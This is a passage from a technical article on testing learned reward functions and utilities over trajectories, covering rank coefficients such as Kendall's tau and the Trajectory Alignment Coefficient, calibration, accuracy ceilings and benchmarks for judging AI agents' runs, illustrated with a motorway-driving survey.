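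One person's answers are related even when they are about different pairs. A nervous passenger, for example, will favour A over B, C and D. If 50 people each answer all six pairs, the counts for the pairs no longer vary independently, and the usual cutoff can be too strict or too lenient. Hamilton and colleagues list versions of the Bradley–Terry model with random effects, and others that use information about the individual judges. Another remedy is to simulate the cutoff by resampling people, keeping each person's answers together. Either way, the number of people limits the test, because asking the same five passengers another thousand questions would reveal very little about anyone else.

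## Does the utility rank trajectories as people do?

To pass the chi-square tests, a utility has to predict what percentage of people will choose each drive. A car that only has to pick the better of two drives just needs a utility that puts them in the right order. In the survey, majorities of passengers ranked the motorway drives in the order A (cautious), B (brisk), D (parked), C (tailgating). The learned utility ranks them B, A, C, D. A rank coefficient is a single number that measures how far two such orders agree.

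### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

Kendall's tau looks at one pair of drives at a time. A pair is concordant if both orders put the same drive ahead, and discordant if they don't. Four drives make six pairs. Both orders put A and B ahead of C and D, which makes four concordant pairs. They disagree about A against B and about C against D. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs and no ties,

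tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q) = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for a random order. The two orders agree on a share (1 + tau) / 2 of the pairs, which is two thirds here, where tau is 0.33. With only four drives, this is weak evidence that the utility ranks them as people do, since 9 of the 24 possible orders would score at least 0.33.

Spearman's correlation looks at positions instead. If d is the difference between a drive's positions in the two orders, and there are n drives and no ties,

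rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Each of the four drives is one place out, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. Rho squares the displacements, so one large displacement lowers rho more than several small ones with the same total. A utility that gave the order B, D, A, C would also have two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.33, but A would be two places too low, and rho would fall to 0.40. Because the same ranking can have a rho of 0.60 and a tau of 0.33, a developer has to say which coefficient they used. Rho also requires a position for every drive, while tau can be calculated from only the pairs that people compared.

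Kendall's tau-b adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here X is the number of pairs tied only in the model's order, and Y is the number tied only in the people's order. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both. For example, the vote of 30 to 20 for A over B could be luck, so a cautious researcher might count it as a tie. Then P = 4, Q = 1 and Y = 1, and tau-b is 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55.

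Tau-b can give a crude model a high score. Suppose a utility gives 0 to tailgating and 1 to everything else. It gets three pairs right and ties the other three, so tau-b is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71, more than twice the learned utility's score. But it rates the other three drives equally, even though the car never moves in one of them. A simpler version, tau-a, divides P − Q by the total number of pairs, which gives this model 0.50.

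Coarse scores make ties common. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared AI systems' runs on the same tasks, from fixing software to playing text adventures. When the only score was success or failure, about 75% of the comparisons were ties. Partial credit reduced this to 50%, and rules that also favour runs that progress sooner reduced it to about 35%. Diaz checked these rules against other measures and against artificial agents of known quality, but not against people's choices. In motorway driving, favouring faster progress would rank a tailgating driver first.

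### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns tau-b into a test for reward functions, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares some pairs of trajectories and may call two of them equal. A computer then orders the same pairs by return and calculates tau-b. The test doesn't require knowing the true reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the result. Neither does reward shaping (a standard way of altering rewards to speed up learning), as long as the trajectories all start in the same way.

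People can also compare probability mixtures of trajectories. In the paper's example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Most people would agree with that order, so the coefficient here is 1. A fourth option is a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above the parked car, but the researchers expect a person would rather stay parked than risk the crash. If so, one of the six pairs is discordant and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

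The mixture shows that the penalty for crashing is too small, since it would have to exceed 90 for the parked car to rank higher. Comparing only the three plain drives could not show this. Drago and colleagues found that the same ranking of trajectories was compatible with opposite rankings of two policies, and mixtures partly resolve that ambiguity. In another example, the learned motorway utility gives an average of 5.31 to a car that drives briskly a third of the time and tailgates the rest, and 5.30 to a car that is always cautious, although few passengers would choose the first car.

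Such questions are harder to answer than ordinary comparisons, though, because a passenger has to imagine a 10% risk instead of watching two videos. The passenger may also dislike risk for its own sake, which an average return doesn't account for. The two user studies of the coefficient used only plain trajectories.

### Does the score help people choose rewards?

For the first study, the researchers recruited 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. They used a simulation called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent on a four-by-four grid tries to spend as little time as possible hungry but can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants watched videos of 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert". They then compared reward functions two at a time, choosing the one they thought better fitted the expert's preferences. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on that reward function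 performed better than agents trained on the other.

Participants succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each function's alignment score, and 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. With the score, they found the task less demanding and took about half as long on average. The time savings were not statistically significant, however, and don't account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

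However, the ranking came from the task's own metric, the number of steps without hunger, and not from a human expert. The same metric decided which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that people can use the score to find a reward that suits a known metric, but not that the score captures what a person prefers. The choices were also between very unequal options. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the better one went without hunger for about 30 to 50 steps out of 200, compared with one or two steps for agents trained on the worse one.

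A follow-up study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* was more realistic. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. This time a person, one of the authors, provided the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. Five participants could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and six could also see the alignment score.

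The researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted how often the spacecraft touched the landing pad. The success rate was 0.63 (standard error 0.18) for the group with the score and 0.20 (standard error 0.20) for the group without it. Five people would produce the second result if one succeeded every time and the other four never did, and a second person who always succeeded would then have doubled the group's rate. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The result is encouraging but could easily fail to replicate.

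The group without the score could have calculated it by counting how many of the 15 pairs their weights got right. If the benefit is real, it comes from getting that count automatically after every change. Even with this help, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

### Training a utility to agree

A computer could adjust the weights instead, but it can't easily maximise a count of pairs. A small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the count gives no hint about which direction to go in. The same paper therefore introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version:

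Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. For the four motorway drives and the majority preferences, Soft-TAC is 0.17 when α is 1 and 0.34 when α is 10. As α grows further, Soft-TAC approaches the ordinary coefficient, 0.33.

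The usual training method, maximum likelihood with the Bradley–Terry formula, responds much more strongly than Soft-TAC to badly wrong predictions. Suppose the model puts the preferred drive 5 units below the other. Slightly raising the preferred drive's utility improves the log-likelihood at a rate of 0.99 per unit, close to the maximum of 1. With α at 1, the same change improves that pair's Soft-TAC term at a rate of only 0.0002 per unit. Training with Soft-TAC therefore does little to correct such pairs and mostly corrects smaller errors. The researchers prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change the best solution, provided that every answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

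Giving up on the pair is useful if the person answered by mistake, but harmful if the person is right and the pair shows a rare danger for which the model's estimate is badly wrong.

In most of the experiments, the difference between the two methods was modest:

- In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards reached the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with the usual method. The difference was not significant, and the simulation's standard reward achieved 100%.
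- In Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, the average return was −23.3 against −30.6 (p = 0.055). Agents with the true reward scored −3.5.
- In Hopper, a hopping robot, the returns were 1,011 and 991, against 2,540 with the true reward.

Soft-TAC's clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers wanted to learn a reward for driving fast. The average lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the usual method and 276.0 with the game's standard reward. But the preferences came from lap times, not from people, and the only weight to learn was the one on progress along the track, which the usual method set to 0.5 and Soft-TAC set to 7.0. The researchers explain that some pairs did not fit the model, and under the usual method these pairs cancelled out the effect of the others.

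They also trained agents to drive aggressively or timidly. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track more often than agents trained by the usual method, but they did not make significantly more overtaking attempts. The timid Soft-TAC agents had fewer collisions than agents with the standard reward, but their advantage over agents trained by the usual method was not quite significant.

As the large weight in the racing experiment suggests, training can raise Soft-TAC just by inflating the scale of the utilities. Doubling every motorway utility, for example, raises it from 0.17 to 0.27 without changing the order of the trajectories. A developer therefore should not put such utilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and read the results as the percentage of people who prefer one trajectory to another.

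### How many comparisons are enough?

To test whether 12 trajectories were enough for Hungry-Thirsty, the researchers scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. They calculated Kendall's tau between the two lists of scores, averaging over 50 random sets of each size.

| Trajectories in the small set | Correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
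| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A dozen trajectories were therefore enough to put most of the reward functions in the right order, but the conditions were favourable. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairs, the task's metric ordered every pair correctly, and the researchers chose equal numbers of poor, middling and good trajectories.

Results were less encouraging in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). Its system uses a language model to write reward functions and a second model, which can interpret video, to compare the agents trained on them. To save computing time, the system trains agents only on the reward functions with the highest alignment scores. The researchers later checked whether these scores could predict which of two reward functions would produce the preferred agent. The predictions were clearly better than guessing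 only once the scores used about 100 preferences. The system had collected only ten per round, for at most four rounds, and the researchers concluded that filtering by score had probably helped little.

These results measure different things. The Hungry-Thirsty test measured how well the small set reproduced the scores of a larger one. The Gran Turismo test measured how well the scores predicted agents' behavior after training, which also depends on how well the training goes. People's answers were also noisier in Gran Turismo. When ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs, two people agreed 78.5% of the time, and the video model's judgments matched people's 74.1% of the time.

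Ten preferences are too few to estimate tau precisely. If N comparisons are independent and have no ties, the standard error of tau is √((1 − tau²) / N). For a utility whose true tau is 0.33, the standard error is 0.30 with ten comparisons, 0.09 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. With ten, the 95% range is about −0.25 to 0.9. Pairs taken from one person's ranking are not independent, so the 66 pairs from 12 trajectories provide less information than 66 independent comparisons would.

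A developer also has to decide whether to compare the utility with the majority answers or with each person's answers. The learned motorway utility scores 0.33 against the six majority answers and 0.31 against the 300 individual answers, so the choice makes little difference for this model. But the majority order scores 1 against the majority answers and only 0.45 against the individual ones, because passengers disagree.

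### Which comparisons?

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that counting pairs can't distinguish a very good reward function from a fairly good one. They tested this on two simulated tasks: finding a key and opening a door on a grid, and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. For each task, they made five reward functions of known quality. Some added a bonus for an irrelevant second goal, such as keeping the robot's body at a certain height.

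Their proposed remedy is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC. It uses the comparisons to build a ladder of policies, from poor to expert:

1. From the preferred trajectories, the computer estimates how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. It trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom of the ladder.
3. It shifts the policy a little towards the better actions, saves the result as the next rung, and repeats until the policy matches the expert.
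4. It runs every policy on the ladder and ranks them by their average return under the reward function it is testing.
5. It calculates Spearman's correlation between that ranking and the order of the rungs.

| Reward function | Alignment coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, door | PPAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Equivalent to the true reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
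| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

Of the two measures, only PPAC separates the reward functions well, but the comparisons were a poor test of the pair count. Every one set an expert's trajectory against a trajectory from the same mid-level policy, so they all tested nearly the same distinction. The motorway drives would have the same problem if researchers compared only A or B with C or D. The learned utility would rank all four pairs correctly and score a perfect 1, hiding both of its mistakes. Adding comparisons of A with B and of C with D reveals them without any new coefficient. In the running task, adding a few trajectories that sacrificed speed for the second goal might have done the same.

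PPAC also depends on assumptions that ordinary preference data do not satisfy. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one optimal expert and all the rejected ones from one weaker policy. In the passenger survey, the brisk drive beats two others and loses to the cautious one, so it belongs to both groups. Wang and colleagues prove that each rung is better than the one below under the true reward, but only if the expert is optimal and the computer's estimates are exact. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker with few comparisons. Nobody asks people about the rungs in between, either. A policy halfway between parking and careful driving might drive at walking pace on a motorway, which passengers could easily like less than either.

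A survey shows how much the choice of comparisons can matter. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, tested a simple priority rule for cars. The rule ranks the trajectory with less collision and less driving on walkways higher. It breaks ties in favor of the trajectory that ends closer to the target, then the shorter one. Twenty-one people watched seven pairs of short videos in a simplified view from above and picked the better trajectory in each pair.

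| Main difference between the two trajectories | Votes for the rule's choice |
|---|---|
| One hits a car | 21 of 21 |
| One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| One takes a shorter route | 19 of 21 |
| One stops before the target | 15 of 21 |
| Both miss the target, one by more | 15 of 21 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

The rule matched 124 of the 146 votes, or 84.9%. It picked the majority's choice in all seven pairs, so no other rule that makes one choice per pair could have matched more votes. The remaining 15% of votes came from people who disagreed with the majority. Pohl and colleagues suspect that the cyclist was hard to see, so some of these votes may not reflect what people wanted.

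The survey can't show whether people put safety first, because safety and distance from the target never favoured different trajectories in the seven pairs. So when Pohl and colleagues put distance ahead of safety, the rule again matched 84.9%. The votes show that both matter more than a short route, because putting route length second instead of third reduced the match to 72.6%.

The survey also doesn't show that people follow a priority rule. A sum that gave safety, distance and route length equal weight matched only 65.1%, because it produced four ties, which count as half right. With two options and each criterion rescaled to 0 or 1, a trajectory that is safer but longer ties with one that is less safe but shorter. Doubling the weights on safety and distance breaks all four ties in the majority's favour, and the weighted sum then matches 84.9%, the same as the priority rule. To tell the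 rules apart, researchers would need pairs in which a small gain in safety means a large loss of progress. Pohl and colleagues recommend adding scenarios that put these aims in conflict.

### Single steps and whole trajectories

Some developers check a learned reward by ranking single moments instead of whole trajectories. A reward can pass this check perfectly and still rank the trajectories wrongly. Suppose one drive has true step rewards of 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7, and another has 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. A learned reward gives 9 where the true reward is 5, and is otherwise correct. It puts all six steps in the right order, so Spearman's correlation over steps is 1. But its totals for the two drives are 11 and 9, so it ranks the worse drive higher.

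Drives of different lengths cause a similar problem. Adding 1 to every step's reward doesn't change how the steps rank, but it adds 20 points to the total for a 20-step drive and only 12 to the total for a 12-step drive.

The opposite can happen too, because errors on single steps may cancel out when added up. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for rewards learned from simulated teachers, whose true preferences the researchers knew.

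| Task | Spearman's correlation over single states | Alignment coefficient over whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| Running robot | 0.710 | 0.898 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | 0.520 | 0.347 |

For the running robot, the learned rewards ordered whole trajectories well despite many errors on single states. The numbers for whole trajectories were lower in the other two tasks, but this doesn't prove that the rewards ranked trajectories less well than steps. The trajectory numbers are Kendall's tau, which is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same level of agreement. For the motorway drives, tau was 0.33 and Spearman's correlation was 0.60. Comparing steps with trajectories would require the same coefficient for both. The coefficient over whole drives is the one that matters if people will judge whole drives.

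### Errors at the top of the ranking

Kendall's tau counts a mistake about the two best drives as much as a mistake about the two worst. Suppose passengers rank four drives A, B, D, C, from best to worst. A utility that ranks them B, A, D, C and one that ranks them A, B, C, D each get one pair wrong, so both have a tau of 0.67. But a car that takes the highest-ranked drive would choose wrongly with the first utility and rightly with the second.

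The problem grows with the number of trajectories. If a utility ranks n trajectories as people do, except that it puts their worst one first, Kendall's tau is 1 − 4/n. With four trajectories this is 0, and with 12 it is 0.67. With 500 it is 0.992, which most people would take for near-perfect agreement, although a system that picks the utility's top trajectory would pick the one people rank last. Spearman's correlation would also be high, at 0.988.

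Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used sets of this size. They learned rewards for simulated lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, and used the alignment coefficient on 500 trajectories to compare each learned reward with a known true one. This avoided training policies on the learned rewards to see how they performed, which would have taken a lot of computation. They also see an advantage in evaluating the whole ranking and not only the top trajectories. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe a reward function in general, but the top of the ranking matters most when a system will act on the reward.

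A developer can check the top of the ranking separately by asking people to compare the trajectories the utility ranks highest with each other and with the ones people like best. This works only if the set includes the dangerous trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected their trajectories while training policies on the true reward, so their set includes behaviour from policies that were still learning to behave well. It is unlikely to include behaviour that only a mistaken reward would encourage, such as the car that waits on the slip road until the motorway is empty.

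## Does the utility predict comparisons it has not seen?

The 300 answers in the passenger survey were not used to set the learned utility's weights, so they can also serve as held-out comparisons. The simplest measure of the utility's predictions is accuracy, the share of answers in which the person chose the drive with the higher utility.

| Drive with the higher utility | Share predicted to choose it | Share who chose it |
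|---|---|---|
| B (brisk) over A (cautious) | 58% | 40% |
| A over C (tailgating) | 54% | 90% |
| A over D (parked) | 57% | 80% |
| B over C | 62% | 80% |
| B over D | 65% | 64% |
| C over D | 53% | 40% |

With 50 answers per pair, the learned utility correctly predicts 197 of the 300 answers, or 66%. Because passengers disagree, no model that makes the same prediction for every passenger could get them all right. The best such a model could do is side with the majority on each pair, which gives an agreement ceiling of 217 correct answers, or 72%. The learned utility reaches 91% of this ceiling, even though it ranks the wrong drive first.

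### Log loss and calibration

Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction is. Log loss takes the probability that the model gave to each answer people actually chose, and averages the negative logarithms:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(chosen answer)

A lower log loss is better. Most reward models learn by minimising log loss on their training answers, as *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, and the same formula can test predictions of new answers. Predicting 50% for every answer gives a log loss of 0.69. The learned utility has a log loss of 0.65. Freely fitted utilities reach 0.56, but they have an advantage because they were fitted to these same answers.

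When these numbers are converted back into probabilities, the typical probability of the chosen answer (the geometric mean) is 50% for the coin, 52% for the learned utility and 57% for the free utilities. The learned utility achieves less than a third of the free utilities' improvement over the coin in log loss, but 70% of their improvement in accuracy. It usually predicts which side people prefer, but provides very little information about how strongly they prefer it.

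Accuracy and log loss can differ much more than this. Multiplying every learned utility by ten leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 66%. But the model now predicts that 97% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% did. Its log loss rises to 1.24, far worse than the coin's.

A log loss means little without a comparison, such as the coin and the free utilities here, because its value depends on how much people disagree. If every pair in a survey split 65 to 35, even a perfect model would have a log loss of 0.65.

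A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often people choose the predicted options. For example, among all the comparisons for which it predicts 70%, people choose the predicted option 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting the predictions into bins, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

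The learned utility's four predictions between 50% and 60% average 56%, and people chose the predicted drive 62.5% of the time. Its two predictions between 60% and 70% average 64%, and people chose the predicted drive 72% of the time. The calibration error is therefore about 7 percentage points, but the average error for individual pairs is 18 points. The model greatly underestimates A's lead over C and D, and it overestimates B against A and C against D, so most of the errors in the 50–60% bin cancel.

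*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather, and it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other. The forecasts are calibrated on average but wrong in both kinds of weather.

A model can also be calibrated but useless, because if the survey randomises which drive comes first, a model that always gives the first drive a 50% chance of being preferred has no calibration error. In *RewardUQ*, the models had calibration errors below 0.1, but the smaller ones made many predictions close to 50%. When Thies and colleagues ranked existing reward models by calibration, the ranking correlated strongly but imperfectly with the models' accuracy on a standard benchmark, so one measure cannot replace the other.

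The order in which researchers store the two options in each comparison can spoil the calculation. If every comparison lists the preferred option first, the first option wins 100% of the time, and a correct prediction of 60% looks like a 40-point error. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a reversed copy of every comparison. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which learns rewards for control tasks, always stores the preferred item second, so its calibration charts cover only half the range of probabilities.

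### How high is the ceiling?

An accuracy ceiling calculated from a few answers per pair is too high. Suppose five people judge each pair by tossing a coin. The majority for each pair will contain three, four or five of them, and its share of the answers will average 69%. A researcher could take 69% as the ceiling even though no model can do better than 50% on new answers.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare images that AI systems had made for the same brief. They trained a small model on the answers, and it was 61% accurate. They compare this with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74%, the average share of designers who sided with their panel's majority. Each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, which raises the average.

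Their published figures allow a fairer comparison. The panel split 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. If we compare each designer with the majority of the other four, and count a tie as half right, the average designer scores about 60%. The trained model may therefore predict the panel about as well as another designer would, even though it scores well below the reported ceiling.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the circularity by splitting the people who judged each item into two groups, then using one group's answers to set the ceiling and the other's to test the model. If a model still scores above the ceiling, the paper treats the result as a sign of a problem. The ceiling may be too low, the test answers may have leaked into training, or the model's score and the ceiling may come from different tests. Zhu and colleagues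 likewise consider any accuracy above 78% on their data suspect.

The driving survey has 50 answers per pair, so its ceiling of 72% is much less inflated. But that ceiling applies only to models that make the same predictions for every passenger. A model that accounted for each passenger's tastes could exceed it, up to the limit set by how often people contradict themselves, which the repeated kidney questions measured.

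### What is new about the new comparisons?

A held-out comparison can be new in several ways, and the split between training and test data determines which kind of prediction the test measures.

The easiest test uses new pairs of known drives. If we leave out the answers comparing A with C and fit free utilities to the other five pairs in the survey, the fit predicts that 85% of people would choose A over C, and 90% did. The prediction is good, but free utilities can't predict anything about a fifth drive, because the fit gives each drive its own number without using any information about what makes a drive good.

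To test a formula over features, researchers need drives that appear in none of the training comparisons. A random split of the comparisons usually doesn't ensure this. If a program cuts ten clips from one merge, some will be in the training data and some in the test data, and a flexible model can do well on the test just by recognising the merge.

Predicting the choices of new people is harder still. Suppose half of all passengers give progress a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 5, with the usual weights on safety and comfort. A model that has learned each passenger's weight from earlier answers will predict the choice between A and B correctly 73% of the time. For a new passenger, the model can do no better than predict B, which is right 57% of the time. A company that wants to use the utility for new customers needs to know the accuracy for new people. Cousins and colleagues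 ran only the easier test on their kidney models, because each model predicted the answers of a person it had already learned from.

Finally, the situation can be new. The learned utility predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but if passengers in fog double the weight they give to safety, only 35% of them will. Test comparisons from clear days would not reveal this error, however many were collected. Similarly, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a particular distribution of comparisons, so a model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another, including the one that results when a program selects the most informative questions.

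### How precise is an accuracy?

For N independent comparisons, the standard error of an accuracy a is √(a(1 − a) / N). For an accuracy of 66%, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 75% with 100 comparisons, and from 63% to 69% with 1,000. With only 100 comparisons, we therefore could not distinguish the learned utility from a model at the 72% ceiling, or from one that is right only 58% of the time.

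These intervals are too narrow when the same people answer many questions, because a model that is wrong about a passenger's tastes will tend to mispredict many of that passenger's answers. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons came from 20 people who answered 50 each, and the correctness of the model's predictions for any two answers from the same person has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimated accuracy is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent. The interval widens to 59–73%, about what 170 independent answers would give. Resampling people rather than individual answers, as in the goodness-of-fit tests, accounts for this correlation.

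### Comparisons between agents' runs

Much of the current interest in utilities over trajectories concerns software agents that work through tasks by calling tools such as search engines and calendars. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test of such utilities with 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and a reward model has to identify the better one.

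About 70% of the runs came from agents working normally. The researchers made the rest by introducing errors, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call. They kept the two runs in each pair similar in length and style, so that a model could not succeed by preferring the longer one.

Language models, not people, decided which run was better. A panel scored each run from 1 to 5 using three judgements, and a further model compared the two runs directly. The researchers kept a pair only if the comparison agreed with the scores. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. This shows that people can answer the questions consistently, but not how far they agree with the language models' labels.

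The researchers tested two main kinds of evaluator. A scalar reward model gives each run a number, so it is a learned utility in the sense used here. A language-model judge reads both runs and picks one. The table compares the best of each kind by average accuracy and also gives the highest accuracy any evaluator reached.

| Type of task | Pairs | Best scalar model (Inf-ORM, 70B) | Best judge (Qwen-Plus) | Highest of all |
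|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 144 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Planning, one request, hard | 158 | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 65% | 69% | 69% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 361 | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| No suitable tool | 275 | 67% | 64% | 76% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 59% | 56% | 85% |

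The scalar model averages 69% and the judge 70%, but both are close to guessing on unsafe requests, where GPT-5 scored 85%. With only 51 pairs, the scalar model's 95% interval on that task runs from about 45% to 72%, so it may do no better than chance. A developer who planned to use it to train agents to refuse unsafe requests would learn little from its average. Newer models may do better than any of these, but it would still be worth looking at each type of task separately.

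Long runs are also a problem, although the pattern is not a simple decline.

| Turns in the run | Scalar models | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 57% | 60% |
| 6–15 | 58% | 63% |
| 16–20 | 65% | 72% |
| 21–30 | 58% | 64% |
| 31 or more | 52% | 66% |

Accuracy is highest for runs of 16 to 20 turns, and scalar models do hardly better than chance on the longest runs. The mix of tasks may explain part of this pattern. For example, runs with no suitable tool average only 2.2 turns, so they probably make up most of the shortest group and may explain its lower accuracy. When the researchers grouped pairs by the amount of text instead, accuracy was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. No single run reaches 30,000 tokens, so probably few pairs exceed 32,000.

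Wang and colleagues also found patterns in the evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered the question directly. They gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent changed nothing, and they overlooked cases in which the user had changed a request halfway through. These errors are systematic, so testing more pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often they occur but would not average them out.

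### Testing where two models disagree

The learned utility and the majority order disagree only about A against B and C against D. A developer choosing between them can ignore the other four pairs, because answers to those pairs add equally to both accuracies.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use this idea to compare ten reward models for chatbot answers. They collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two models R and S and two answers x and y, the discrepancy is

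|(R(x) − R(y)) − (S(x) − S(y))|

For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, a judge chose the better answer in the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most, 450 pairs in all. A reward model won when it agreed with the judge and its rival did not. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these wins then ranked the reward models.

In the driving example, after rescaling, B leads A by 0.53 in the learned utility, but A leads B by 0.29 in the freely fitted one. The discrepancy, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.83. This is the largest of any pair, so A and B would be the first comparison put to people. The next would be A and C, but A scores higher than C in both utilities and only the size of the lead differs, so the answer would not help decide between the two utilities.

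The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did well on the benchmark but came last in this ranking, agreeing with the judge on only 25% of its pairs. The top model agreed on 92%. Repeating the procedure five times gave nearly the same ranking, while choosing pairs at random gave much less stable rankings.

These percentages measure how often a model agrees with the judge when it and another model prefer opposite answers, which is different from ordinary accuracy. Exactly one of the two models agrees with the judge on each such pair, so the average over all models has to be close to 50%, and it was 49.9%. A model with 25% may be right about most ordinary pairs, and one with 92% may make a mistake that all its rivals share, in which case the method would never select the pairs that reveal it. Discrepancy testing is a good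 way to find out which of two utilities is better, but measuring how often either is right requires randomly chosen pairs.

The judge was again a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 200 of the pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, which supports the ranking of these models. But the test covered written answers, not trajectories, and three language researchers may not share the preferences of a product's users. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* warns that treating a judge's answers as people's answers can make the fitted reward differ from what people want.

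### Questions with known answers

We can check some predictions without a new survey, because nearly everyone would agree on the answer. If two drives are identical except that one keeps a longer gap in heavy traffic, the utility should not rank that drive lower. A developer can make thousands of such pairs by changing one feature at a time.

The test is worthwhile only if the model could fail it. A weighted sum with positive weights always passes, but a neural network or a reward tree might fail. In Bewley and colleagues' reward tree for chasing a jet, for example, moving the aircraft further away would have exposed the mistaken leaf without any new flights.

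Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used both held-out comparisons and known answers to check utilities fitted to the choices of seven language models. No human preferences were involved, but the procedure would also work for people:

1. They took between 136 and 168 outcomes in each of four areas: religions, animals, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas.
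2. They set aside 5% of all possible pairs in each area, between 459 and 701 pairs, for testing.
3. They asked about each of the other pairs they sampled in both orders, and counted an unclear reply as half a vote for each outcome.
4. They fitted a separate utility for each language model and area, using Thurstone's version of the choice model.
5. They required at least 85% accuracy on the pairs they had set aside. All 28 utilities passed, with an average of 94%.
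6. They checked that saving more lives of the same kind always scored higher. For each religion, species and country, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the number saved and the utility.

The average correlation was 0.9998, and the lowest for any language model and area was 0.998. The result held even for outcomes the models ranked low. For Qwen3.6-Plus, saving one, two and 60 cockroaches had utilities of −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94, which were in the right order even though all three were near the bottom of its ranking.

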